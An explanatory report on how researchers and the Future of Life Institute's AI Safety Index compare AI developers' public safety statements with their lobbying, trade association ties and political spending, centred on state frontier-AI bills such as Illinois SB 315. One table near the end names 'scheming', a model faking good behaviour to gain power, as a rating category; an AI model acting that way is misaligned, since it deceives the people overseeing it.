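# Do AI developers lobby for the safety rules they say they want? How researchers compare public positions, lobbying and trade association membership

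## What is compared, and where the evidence comes from

AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. Several of their leaders say in public that advanced AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it. The companies also try to shape the laws that govern them. They employ lobbyists, answer government consultations and pay dues to associations that lobby for whole industries, and some of their executives fund election campaigns. Researchers, campaign groups and journalists compare the public statements with this political conduct, and some of them grade the companies on the results.

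A case from Illinois shows what such a comparison involves. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that the industry wanted "smart regulation" for the real risks of AI, according to Malay Mail's *Google's AI boss calls for urgent research into threats* (2026). On 5 June the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked the governor of Illinois, JB Pritzker, to veto SB 315, a bill requiring the largest developers to hire outside safety auditors every year. CCIA appears in Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, which lists the politically active groups that get the most money from the company's US policy team. Pritzker signed the bill a month later. Eight days after that, Hassabis proposed a US standards body that would test powerful models before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led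 global AI watchdog* (2026).

Google may have paid for opposition to the kind of rule its own executive, Hassabis, was asking for. That depends on whether CCIA speaks for Google and whether an audit in Illinois is the kind of rule he had in mind.

A developer's public safety position is what the company or its leaders say in public about AI risk and the rules they want. Policy engagement is everything a company does to inform or influence law and regulation. InfluenceMap's *Comments and Questions*, a guide to the organisation's ratings of corporate climate lobbying, takes its definition of policy engagement from a 2013 United Nations guide and counts advertising, research sponsorship and campaign funding as well as lobbying. Direct lobbying, a narrower category, is contact with legislators or officials by the company's own staff or by lobbyists it hires.

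A trade association is an organisation that member companies fund to lobby for them. The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM and Meta, has set one up to promote open-source AI, and its website lists the publicity and publishing work that the dues pay for. A registered position is a stance, such as "oppose unless amended", that a company or association formally files on a named bill. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Attribution means treating the act of an association, executive or parent company as evidence of the developer's own position. Most disputes over ratings are about attribution.

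### What the public records contain

In the United States, organisations that lobby the federal government beyond a modest threshold file a report every quarter. The report gives a total sum, the names of the lobbyists, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and the bills and topics they raised. It has no field for the organisation's position, so companies on opposite sides of a bill can file identical entries. It also doesn't break down the total by topic, so a large company's figure combines AI with tax, antitrust and whatever else its lobbyists worked on that quarter.

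The topics of lobbying are also hard to identify. Filers pick a broad issue area from a fixed menu, which includes taxes and defense but not AI, and then describe the details in a free-text field. For *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) therefore searched the filings for words such as "artificial intelligence" and "data centers". They warn that any such search undercounts, since a client who writes "energy infrastructure" may well be lobbying about data centers. Some work never appears in the filings. They give the example of the Data Center Coalition, which a former chairman of the federal energy regulator represents in the internal process of a regional power market.

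A drop in a company's lobbying total may reflect a change in how it reports its spending rather than less lobbying. Google spent more than $21 million on federal lobbying in 2018, the most of any US corporation, and its reported spending then fell by two thirds in two years. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* attributes part of the fall to the dismissal of outside lobbying firms and part to a legal choice about how to report. That choice excludes lobbying by executives from the disclosed figure, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2025). The exclusion matters a good deal for AI, where chief executives do much of the talking to politicians themselves.

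Federal documents do occasionally state a position. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* names 25 backers of the framework and of the SANDBOX Act, a bill that would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. The backers include Meta, Microsoft and the trade associations TechNet and NetChoice. But the list is publicity for one senator's proposals, and it doesn't include opponents.

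State legislative records are more informative. In Illinois, people and organisations file "witness slips" before a committee hearing to register as proponents, opponents or neutral. In California, committee staff write an analysis of each bill and usually list the registered support and opposition at the end. These records are the closest thing a lobbying organisation has to a voting record, but they can leave out important details. In its letter *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Bos, 2026), NetChoice asked Governor Pritzker to veto the bill or, failing that, to use a partial veto to strike a single subsection. A slip marked "opponent" would not have shown the second request. A slip also applies only to the bill's text at the time, and a company that files nothing may be neutral or may be leaving the lobbying to its trade association.

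The European Union's Parliament, Council and Commission jointly run a Transparency Register. Registered organisations declare their yearly lobbying costs, usually as a range, the staff involved, the EU laws they follow and the associations they belong to. The Commission also publishes the meetings its senior officials hold with lobbyists. Like the US federal reports, these records show that a company followed the AI Act and roughly how much it spent on all its EU lobbying, but not what it wanted from the Act.

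Researchers need a company's own words to establish what it wanted. Responses to public consultations are dated and give the company's full reasoning, but companies write them for publication, often before a legal text exists. Letters and position papers that journalists obtain through leaks or freedom of information requests tend to be franker and may contain proposed amendments line by line. Which of these documents surface is largely a matter of luck. For example, the US Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, so a memo to a senator's office becomes public only if somebody leaks or publishes it. A developer with no embarrassing letter on record may have written none, or its letters may never have been made public.

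Membership lists are the least informative record, though many accusations rest on them. Google's list gives only names, without sums or policy positions. It includes CCIA, NetChoice, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, which all lobby on technology law, alongside the American Civil Liberties Union, a dance foundation and the Chicago Football Classic. The list does not distinguish a board seat from a sponsored dinner. InfluenceMap, looking at climate policy, also criticized the lack of positions, and pointed out that a Google executive sits on the board of the California Chamber of Commerce, which the list does not reveal. The associations' own announcements add little. TechNet welcomed Anthropic and OpenAI as new members in press releases about innovation and leadership that do not mention any bill.

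### Support and consistency

Raters can use this evidence to produce two different scores. A support score measures how far a company backs stronger safety rules, regardless of its public statements, while a consistency score measures how well its political conduct matches those statements, whether they favor or oppose stronger rules.

Suppose a rater scores the statements and conduct of two invented companies from −2 (against stronger safety rules) to +2 (in favour). Company A says publicly that AI needs no regulation and lobbies against every bill, so it gets −2 for both. Company B calls for mandatory audits but lobbies to make them voluntary, so it gets +2 for its statements and −1 for its conduct. B scores higher than A on support, which measures conduct alone. A does better on consistency, which measures the gap between statements and conduct, because its gap is zero and B's is three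 points. B could close most of its gap by no longer calling for audits, but that would not improve safety.

So a bad consistency score tells readers about candour, not about whose lobbying does the most damage. The difficulty with a support score is that somebody must decide what a good rule looks like. InfluenceMap's climate ratings are support scores. Its analysts code each piece of evidence on a five-point scale and compare it with benchmarks from the UN's climate science panel and from governments, never with the company's own promises.

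*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' commitments with their safety practices, but not with their lobbying. The researchers split the eight commitments that 16 companies had made to the White House from 2023 onwards into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then looked for public documents from each company that proved fulfilment. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. A zero on an indicator meant only that the researchers had found no sufficient document, so the scores partly measure how much a company publishes. None of the eight commitments was a promise to support legislation, so a company could score 100% while lobbying against safety bills.

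### When a charge of inconsistency is fair

A real contradiction, rather than an apparent one, should meet four conditions: the statement and the lobbying come from the same speaker, fall in the same period and concern the same subject, and the statement is detailed enough for the lobbying to contradict it. The Illinois case does not clearly meet any of them.

Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, but a separate government affairs team handles Google's lobbying. Google's *Transparency* says the head of that team works with the company's chief legal officer, who reports to Google's chief executive. CCIA is a further step removed from Hassabis. On the same page, Google says that it respects the independence of trade associations and that supporting a group does not mean endorsing its entire agenda. It is easy for Google to say this while it keeps funding such groups, but it is also plainly true of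 any association with dozens of members. Google's own view of SB 315 would settle the matter, but it is hard to find. When the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly backed it, while Google, xAI and Meta did not immediately answer requests for comment, according to a news report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Executives' political activity, like that of trade associations, is hard to attribute to a company. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that no outside political group speaks for the company and that its president supports the super PAC Leading the Future in a personal capacity. Readers can doubt how separate the president's money is from the company's interests, but they cannot assume the two are identical.

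Timing matters because companies change their minds and legislatures change their bills. Hassabis used the phrase "smart regulation" in February and again at an event that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) wrote up in June, so he made the general call both before and after the CCIA letter. The detailed proposal came 39 days after the letter, so it does not show that Google was contradicting itself on 5 June. In June 2025, CCIA (2025) urged New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to veto the state's RAISE Act, partly because it would hold developers responsible for what third parties did with their models. By December, the negotiated text no longer banned releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). An organisation that opposed the June version did not necessarily oppose the law New York ended up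 with.

The two sides of the Illinois case concern similar but not identical subjects. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) objects to a single duty, the yearly audit of whether a developer complies with the law. CCIA argues that no recognised standards, licences or pool of qualified auditors exist for this work, and that Illinois should study the question first, as Virginia has decided to do. Hassabis wants a body that would test the models themselves for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, up to 30 days before release and at first only with the developer's consent. Someone could support this testing and still oppose the audit. One could even argue that Hassabis's body would supply some of the standards CCIA says are missing. The two do differ on timing, since CCIA asked the state to wait and Hassabis wanted the new body running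 within months.

Most public statements are too vague to compare with lobbying positions. A company can support "smart regulation" and still lobby against any particular rule by calling it badly designed. Google says it favours flexible policies with appropriate safeguards, and OpenAI says in its policy agenda that it supports policies that help society respond to the opportunities and challenges of AI. Neither statement is specific enough to conflict with a lobbying position. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it does not mention any law. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, read 75 safety documents from three AI companies and found "selective calls for regulation" and much vagueness about who would be accountable to whom. Wang and colleagues had the same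 problem with the White House commitments, whose wording often left it unclear what would count as keeping them.

Some statements do pass. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares what three chief executives were asking for by July 2026:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block the release of a model from its first day.
- Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body, with voluntary reviews that might later become compulsory.
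- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a US-led international forum to certify countries and companies.

If Anthropic now lobbied against giving any agency the power to block a release, it would fully contradict its public position. The same lobbying by Google would be harder to fault. A rater who recorded only that all three men "want regulation" would miss this difference.

Strict standards for a charge of inconsistency favour companies that make only vague statements, because a company that never says anything precise can't fail the test. This is a good reason to keep a support score next to the consistency score, since vague statements don't improve a company's record of defeating bills.

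### Wanting regulation and opposing a bill

In September 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet and 11 other organisations asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Near the top of *SB 1047 (Wiener) Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models* (California Chamber of Commerce, 2024), they agree that efforts to regulate AI safety are "critical". An organisation can consistently favour regulation and oppose a particular bill. The signatories also gave specific reasons that a sincere supporter of safety rules could share. They objected that a developer would be liable for harm from a model that somebody else had modified, that operators of computing clusters would have to collect personal data on their customers, and that the bill selected models by computing power and cost, although a cheaper model might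 be just as dangerous.

Opposing several bills is harder to reconcile with stated support for regulation than opposing one, because each rejected bill leaves fewer rules that the supporter might have meant. The coalition also said it would support an executive order or a bill the following year, perhaps one that built on new federal safety standards. That offer can be checked against the next year's bill, SB 53, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called much narrower than its predecessor and very light-touch. The signatories' response to SB 53 is better evidence of what they meant in 2024 than anything in the letter.

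### The laws and bills

Six measures recur in the evidence: the EU AI Act, which covers many uses of AI, and five American measures that deal with "frontier" developers, who build the most capable models. California Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, as Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* reported. GZERO Media quotes the veto letter of 29 September 2024, in which he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Exactly a year later, the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) announced that he had signed SB 53. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) sets out the law's duties.

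Illinois's SB 315 followed the California and New York models and added an audit requirement, the first by a state according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The revenue threshold is $500 million a year, according to the Daily Herald, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. Unlike these measures, SB 3444, also from Illinois, would protect developers from lawsuits (Fortune, 2026).

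| Measure | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bans some uses of AI and regulates high-risk ones; makers of general-purpose models must document them, and makers of the most powerful must also assess and reduce systemic risks | In force since August 2024, in stages; duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 |
| SB 1047 (California) | Would have required safety plans, a full shutdown capability and reasonable care against critical harms | Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
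| SB 53 (California) | Large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents to the state | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Hochul signed it in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Similar duties to SB 53, plus a yearly independent audit | Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
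| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Would free frontier developers from liability for causing death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or over $1 billion in property damage | Before the General Assembly in April 2026 |

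## The AI Safety Index: an expert panel grades policy engagement

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has graded leading AI developers on safety since late 2024. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. Most of its 37 indicators concern technical and internal matters, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, watermarks and protection for whistleblowers. One indicator, Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations, covers what the companies do about laws like SB 53 and SB 315.

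The panel grades companies on groups of indicators, called domains. Policy engagement shares its domain with nine other indicators, so companies get no separate grade for it. Readers can see the evidence that FLI gave the reviewers and the grade for the whole domain, but they can't tell how much the lobbying evidence affected that grade.

### From evidence to grade

FLI's indicator covers a company's part in shaping or responding to laws on AI safety. The evidence includes public statements, consultation responses, testimony, work on drafting rules and standards, and participation in trade associations or coalitions that lobby on safety. FLI collects it to find out which companies take "a proactive stance on raising the bar for sensible protections", but doesn't define "sensible". As described, the indicator measures support for safety rules, not consistency.

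The list does not include lobbying expenditure, which is arguably reasonable because the federal totals reveal so little. But without it, the reviewers can't tell a company that sent one letter against a bill from one that ran a long and expensive campaign. The evidence does include some political money. The 2026 entries mention Anthropic's $20 million donation to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safeguards, and the super PAC Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president co-founded.

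FLI's staff then fill in an evidence sheet, writing a sentence or two about each company on each law and usually adding a link. They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two days before CCIA asked Governor Pritzker to veto SB 315. Google's entry therefore includes CCIA's earlier comments against the bill, but not the veto request or Hassabis's July proposal for a testing body.

FLI also sends every company a survey, whose four parts cover whistleblowing, outside testing, the internal use of new models, and safety practices and teams. None is about lobbying, so a company that thinks FLI has misread its position on a bill has no obvious place to say so.

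The sheets and survey answers go to a panel, which in 2026 had seven members, most of them academics. Reviewers grade only the domains that match their expertise, giving each company one letter grade per domain and adding comments if they wish. FLI sets no weights within a domain, so one reviewer may treat opposition to a safety bill as decisive while another ignores it.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) converts the reviewers' letter grades into numbers on the scale that American universities use, where A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A− is 3.7, B+ is 3.3 and F is 0. It averages the reviewers' numbers within each domain, then averages the six domain scores. The winter edition of FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2025) lists a score for every domain, so anyone can check the calculation. Anthropic scored 3.18 for risk assessment, 2.43 for current harms, 2.65 for safety frameworks, 1.22 for existential safety,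 2.82 for governance and 3.74 for information sharing, which average 2.67. Its published grade is C+, because FLI rounds down and a B− starts at 2.7.

In that edition, FLI calculated a domain score only if at least three reviewers had graded the domain. The 2026 edition doesn't repeat this rule and gives only letter grades for the domains.

### How the indicator changed

In the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the indicator was called Lobbying on AI Safety Regulations. The evidence sheet was a grid of seven companies and three sub-indicators: the EU AI Act, comprehensive state regulation in the US (SB 1047 and the RAISE Act), and preemption, which means a federal law or order that stops states from enforcing their own AI rules. FLI entered "No publicly available information found" in 9 of the 21 cells, including all six for the Chinese developers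 DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai).

For the December edition, FLI renamed the indicator, moved it to another domain and replaced the grid with a free-form entry for each company. It also began to count work on drafting regulations and standards, so DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which was new to the index, had work that counted. The July 2026 edition added the French developer Mistral and a heading for SB 315.

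| Edition | Name | Domain | Share of the total under equal weights | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Lobbying on AI Safety Regulations | Governance and accountability (5 indicators) | 1/30 | 7 |
| December 2025 | Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations | Information sharing (10 indicators) | 1/60 | 8 |
| July 2026 | Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations | Information sharing (10 indicators) | 1/60 | 9 |

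The move halved the indicator's nominal share. It also means that reviewers now weigh lobbying against things like published system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives its chatbot), signatures on voluntary codes and reports of misuse, rather than against a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers, as they did in July 2025.

### What the grades mean

FLI gives the reviewers a short description of each grade in the information-sharing domain. Every grade has a single description, which the table splits in two:

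| Grade | Disclosure and cooperation | Regulation and public messaging |
|---|---|---|
| A | Detailed, verifiable disclosures; full cooperation with outside evaluators | Advocates stronger safety standards in public and to legislators |
| B | Clear information on key points; engages with external processes | Supports most safety initiatives, with some self-interest |
| C | Limited or curated information; selective participation | Mixed or neutral positions on safety regulation |
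| D | Rarely discloses anything meaningful; inconsistent cooperation | Plays down risks or discourages stronger oversight |
| F | Withholds or distorts information; no credible cooperation | Actively undermines safety regulation or misleads the public on risk |

The scale combines how much a company publishes, which rules it supports and how honest it is about risk. A company could publish everything about its models and fight every safety bill, which would fit an A for disclosure and an F for policy. A reviewer might settle on a C, which would describe neither. OpenAI is a milder case. It publishes a rulebook of about 28,000 words on how its models should behave and reports regularly on misuse, but it opposed SB 1047 and has supported preemption.

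The scale does not measure whether a company's conduct matches its statements. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics". Mistral got a D−, though a consistency score might give a higher grade to a company that promises little.

Reviewers still comment on inconsistency, and FLI's advice has moved toward addressing it. In December 2025, FLI told OpenAI and Google DeepMind to reduce their lobbying against state rules on AI safety. In the 2026 edition, FLI drops that advice and asks both companies to align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments. A company could comply either by supporting more bills or by weakening its commitments. The grading scale partly discourages weaker commitments, since a company that starts to play down risks moves closer to a D.

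### The 2026 grades and the reviewers' remarks

| Company | Information sharing, December 2025 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A− (3.74) | B+ |
| OpenAI | B (3.00) | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.28) | B− |
| Meta | D− (0.85) | D+ |
| Z.ai | C− (1.92) | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ (1.54) | D |
| xAI | C (2.20) | D |
| DeepSeek | C− (1.74) | D− |
| Mistral | Not included | D− |

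The grade changes don't match the new lobbying evidence well. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 between the two editions, but its grade fell. The only addition for Google was CCIA's opposition to the same bill, yet Google DeepMind's score rose by at least 0.4 points. OpenAI's fall may have been tiny, because any score below 3.00 is a B− or worse. The material on Leading the Future was also added to OpenAI's entry. The other nine indicators and the change in the panel, which lost two members and gained one, may account for the rest.

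The reviewers' comments are more informative than the letter grades. FLI reports that the reviewers credited Anthropic with "generally positive policy engagement" and found OpenAI and Google DeepMind more hostile to safety regulation.

The panel criticised OpenAI for its shifting position, citing its opposition to SB 53, its later claim of "reverse federalism", a reversal on Illinois legislation within a month and its connection to Leading the Future. The evidence sheet supports only part of this. FLI's staff entered "No public stance" for OpenAI under SB 53. The closest the sheet comes to showing opposition is a letter urging Governor Newsom to harmonise California's rules with federal and international ones instead of adding the state's own. The letter can reasonably be read as resistance to SB 53, but then the staff should have recorded it that way. The phrase "reverse federalism" comes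 from OpenAI's endorsement of Illinois's SB 315, which argued for a common baseline among the states. The sheet has no other entry for OpenAI on Illinois, so it doesn't show what position OpenAI had reversed.

At Google DeepMind, the reviewers saw a gap between what Hassabis conveys in public and how Google acts "as a political entity", and they called the company "largely uncooperative on policy". The evidence under another indicator includes Hassabis's call to take AI as seriously as climate change, but also a remark by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, at the Paris AI summit in 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Google's lobbying fits what Pichai says fairly well and what Hassabis says poorly, so the gap may be between Hassabis and Pichai, who runs the company that does the lobbying. FLI had hinted at this in July 2025, when it advised better coordination between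 DeepMind's safety team and Google's policy team.

The evidence on Google is also less direct than the remark suggests. FLI records Google or DeepMind as acting for itself on the EU AI Act, SB 1047 and preemption, but it records only the positions of trade associations on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

The reviewers described xAI as "largely silent on most policy questions" apart from Elon Musk's individual support for SB 1047, and saw a gap between Musk's communications and the company's. The sheet lists "No public stance" for xAI under the EU AI Act, SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and preemption. In July 2025 the panel had treated the same evidence more generously. Reviewers gave xAI credit for Musk's post on SB 1047, and the company scored 1.85 for governance, slightly more than OpenAI's 1.70. The 2026 assessment seems fairer. Musk runs xAI, so his post counts for something, but it was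 a single post in 2024, and FLI found no action by the company in the following two years.

FLI sums up these three cases in a key finding, "Safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior", and writes that leaders' "reassuring" messages diverge from their companies' conduct. "Reassuring" doesn't fit Musk well, since he told a jury in 2026 that AI "could kill us all". On this evidence, his company's failing is that it has done so little about the danger he warns of.

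### One sixtieth of the total

If reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally, policy engagement would make up a tenth of its domain. The domain is one of six, so the indicator would carry 1/60 of the overall score. An F is worth 0 and an A is worth 4.0. A company that went from the worst conduct on safety laws to an A would therefore gain

4.0 × 1/10 × 1/6 ≈ 0.07 points.

Meta, which scored 1.32 overall in July 2026, would rise to 1.39 and keep its D+. Google DeepMind would go from 2.01 to 2.08 and keep its C.

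Equal weighting is an assumption, and reviewers may well care more about lobbying than about system prompts. In July 2025 FLI reported that the panel had treated advocacy on regulation as "a significant factor". But even if every reviewer had let policy engagement decide half of the domain grade in 2026, going from F to A on it would have raised a company's overall grade by 0.33 points, and Meta would still have had a D+. The overall grade can't serve as a rating of lobbying, because a company could oppose every safety bill and still do well through its testing and internal rules.

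Policy engagement has a small weight, but it can still change a company's grade when the overall score is near a boundary. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 in December to 2.28 in July, and because a C+ starts at 2.3, its grade dropped to a C. Under equal weights, OpenAI would have kept its C+ if its policy engagement grade alone had been about 1.2 points higher, a little more than one full letter. FLI seems to have confused the two grades itself, since the 2026 scorecard gives OpenAI a C and the text above it gives a C+.

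### How good is the evidence?

FLI prefers companies' own documents, and the July 2025 sheet links to several, including letters on SB 1047 and responses to a federal consultation. Much of the rest is news coverage. A few sources are weaker, such as a post about preemption on the blogging site Medium, which FLI cites for OpenAI's concerns about state rules. Eight of the links carry a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links. The articles may be sound, but a chatbot's choice of sources is hard for others to reproduce, and FLI promises consistent search protocols for all companies.

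Later editions repeat older findings in shorter form, often without the links, and sometimes lose part of the meaning. In July 2025 FLI wrote that Anthropic had influenced changes to SB 1047 that "softened key provisions". In the 2026 edition FLI wrote that Anthropic "actively shapes the final version" of the bill. A reviewer who saw only the second wording would not learn that the changes had weakened the bill.

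FLI also treats the same association differently for different companies. In 2026 it wrote that Meta opposed the RAISE Act "through multiple affiliated groups", but that industry groups with ties to Google opposed the bill. Two of the groups, CCIA and Tech:NYC, are the same in both cases. FLI had noted in 2025 that Meta co-founded Tech:NYC, which might justify the stronger wording for that group but not for CCIA. On SB 53, FLI lists TechNet's opposition under Google. OpenAI and Anthropic have also joined TechNet, but FLI doesn't mention it in their entries or say whether they were members at the time.

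#### Empty cells

The Chinese companies' entries contain the least evidence. In 2026, DeepSeek's entry lists only its role in drafting a voluntary national standard on the security of generative AI, and Alibaba Cloud's lists only its role in drafting a binding standard on labelling AI-generated content. Z.ai's is blank. A blank entry might mean that the company did not lobby, that it lobbied in private, or that FLI's staff failed to find the evidence. The scale has no grade for "not enough evidence", so reviewers have to grade the blank entry as it stands or rely on the other nine indicators.

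A company with no lobbying evidence could still outscore one known to have lobbied against safety rules. In July 2025, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI each scored 1.35 for governance with no lobbying evidence. Google DeepMind scored 1.00 and Meta 0.85, after reviewers had marked both down for lobbying against safety rules. The domain had four other indicators, so lobbying can't explain the whole difference, but a documented record of opposition could clearly hurt a company's score more than having no record.

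FLI acknowledged part of this problem in 2025, when it called its own method "rather Western-centric". It has since given reviewers background on Chinese law and noted that companies there may have different channels for policy engagement. Counting work on standards is a sensible response, but it doesn't show whether a company joined a drafting group to make a rule stricter or to weaken it. FLI notes that the standard DeepSeek worked on doesn't mention frontier AI risks.

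Mistral's entry is nearly as short, although the company is based in the EU and had a major AI law to respond to. The entry's one sentence gives Mensch's view that the AI Act is far from ideal but workable. It doesn't mention what the company did while legislators were negotiating the Act.

#### Anthropic and the federal standard

In 2025 Anthropic opposed a federal measure that would have overridden state AI laws. Amodei argued that states should keep the authority to set transparency and safety standards. Later that year the company endorsed SB 53 and wrote that it would rather have federal rules for frontier AI safety than "a patchwork of state regulations". FLI describes this as "deviating from its previous stance".

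The two positions are compatible. Somebody can prefer one federal law to fifty state laws and still object when Congress bans the state laws without passing a federal one. According to FLI's summary, Anthropic "still prefers" a federal framework but considered California's action necessary because AI was advancing so fast. The emphasis did change, from the rights of states to the drawbacks of a patchwork. But the positions would contradict each other only if Anthropic had backed preemption with nothing to replace the state rules, and the sheet has no evidence of that.

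OpenAI also used the word "patchwork" in its letter to Newsom, but it was asking California to align with federal and international rules, whereas Anthropic was endorsing a California bill. A rater who considered only the companies' statements, and not their conduct, would give the two similar ratings.

### Campaigners as examiners

In FLI's index, companies lose marks for opposing the kind of law that FLI itself wants. On 4 December 2026 FLI published a draft bill, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which would require independent safety tests before companies use or release powerful systems and would ban the most dangerous ones. FLI's home page lists the index among its recent projects, next to campaigns such as Protect What's Human. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, a report on the 2026 edition, notes that FLI has long advocated aggressive action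 on catastrophic risk and that several prominent panellists share its concerns. One panellist, Sneha Revanur, founded and leads Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

FLI has several safeguards against such problems. It says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It asks them to apply absolute standards, averages their grades, publishes the evidence they saw and lists an address for corrections on its website. Publishing the evidence is the most valuable safeguard because it lets outsiders find errors like those described above. The assurance about conflicts of interest is weaker. FLI may mean financial ties, but the head of a group that campaigns for AI laws has an obvious interest in how companies respond to them.

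Not every reviewer grades every domain, so averaging limits one reviewer's influence less than the size of the panel suggests. If only three graded information sharing, the minimum in December 2025, a reviewer who marked a company one letter grade lower would cut its domain score by 0.33 and its overall score by 0.06. That is nearly as much as the overall score would change if the company went from F to A on policy engagement. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether Revanur graded this domain or whether her grades differed from those of the academics.

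Still, the charge of bias is easy to overstate. Every support score reflects such preferences, and FLI's are at least well known. Most of the facts on the sheet, such as Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 and SB 315 and Meta's lobbying against SB 1047, don't depend on them. A reader who believes that state AI laws do more harm than good could use the same evidence to reverse the ranking. FLI's errors also don't all favour one side. It left out Anthropic's part in weakening SB 1047, which makes the company look better, but it also reported a change of position on preemption that probably didn't happen.

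FLI's own agenda has a clearer effect on the choice of indicators. Two of the ten in this domain measure how companies respond to FLI itself, by checking whether they answered its survey and whether they endorsed its October 2025 statement. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Under equal weights, these two indicators carry 1/30 of the total, twice as much as a company's entire record on safety legislation. Among the nine companies' leaders, FLI found only one signatory, Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang.

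Mistral has objected to the index on different grounds. It told Axios that the approach penalises open-weight models, which customers can download and adapt, because those customers decide which safety controls to build in. It also said there is a risk in letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. The objection about open-weight models is fair for the indicators that test a developer's own safeguards, but it has little to do with policy engagement, where Mistral's entry is nearly empty. Axios carried no reply from OpenAI, Google or xAI to the remarks about their lobbying.

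Companies also choose whether to answer the index's survey. Three of seven did so in July 2025, five of eight in December and five of nine in 2026, when Meta joined and xAI dropped out. Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions and that the turnout "shows that they care". Companies also have a simpler reason to answer, because replying counts towards their grade.

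## Catalogues that pair statements with actions

A catalogue of corporate conduct uses the same kind of evidence as the AI Safety Index but doesn't assign grades. The compiler sets a company's public statements beside its lobbying, links to documents and lets readers decide how much the difference matters. But the compiler still chooses which items to include and summarizes each one briefly, and two careful people can summarize the same letter to a governor in opposite ways.

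### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman, who worries that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, ran the website AI Lab Watch to track what AI companies do about safety. One of its pages covered policy advocacy. He called the page "new-ish" in the site's newsletter, also named *AI Lab Watch*, in July 2024, and published a summary of it in September 2025.

He organised this record by law rather than by company. For SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, federal preemption and the EU AI Act, he noted in a line or two who was for or against each, and linked to letters, social media posts and news reports. He used only public information, though he suspected that companies were even more hostile to regulation in private. He also listed companies' formally registered positions on SB 1047, which FLI's 2026 sheet does not give: "oppose unless amended" for Google, "concerns" for Meta and "support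 if amended" for Anthropic.

The record includes Stein-Perlman's own judgments, such as his description of OpenAI's letter on SB 53 as wrong and deceitful. He thought SB 53 and the RAISE Act were too weak to make much difference, although he deferred to experts who thought better of them. He also believed that every leading US developer opposed strong regulation to some degree. But in a comment under *Questions for labs*, he wrote that companies may sometimes be right to say somewhat different things about policy in public and in private.

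Policy advocacy had no weight of its own in the site's scores. AI Lab Watch (2025) rated seven companies in seven categories:

| Category | Weight |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% |
| Preventing "scheming", in which a model fakes good behaviour to gain power | 21% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% |
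| Planning | 6% |

None of the categories that make up the score is about lobbying. Anthropic came first in July 2025 with 27%, ahead of Google DeepMind with 21% and OpenAI with 17%. The three companies' treatment of safety bills was covered only in the separate record.

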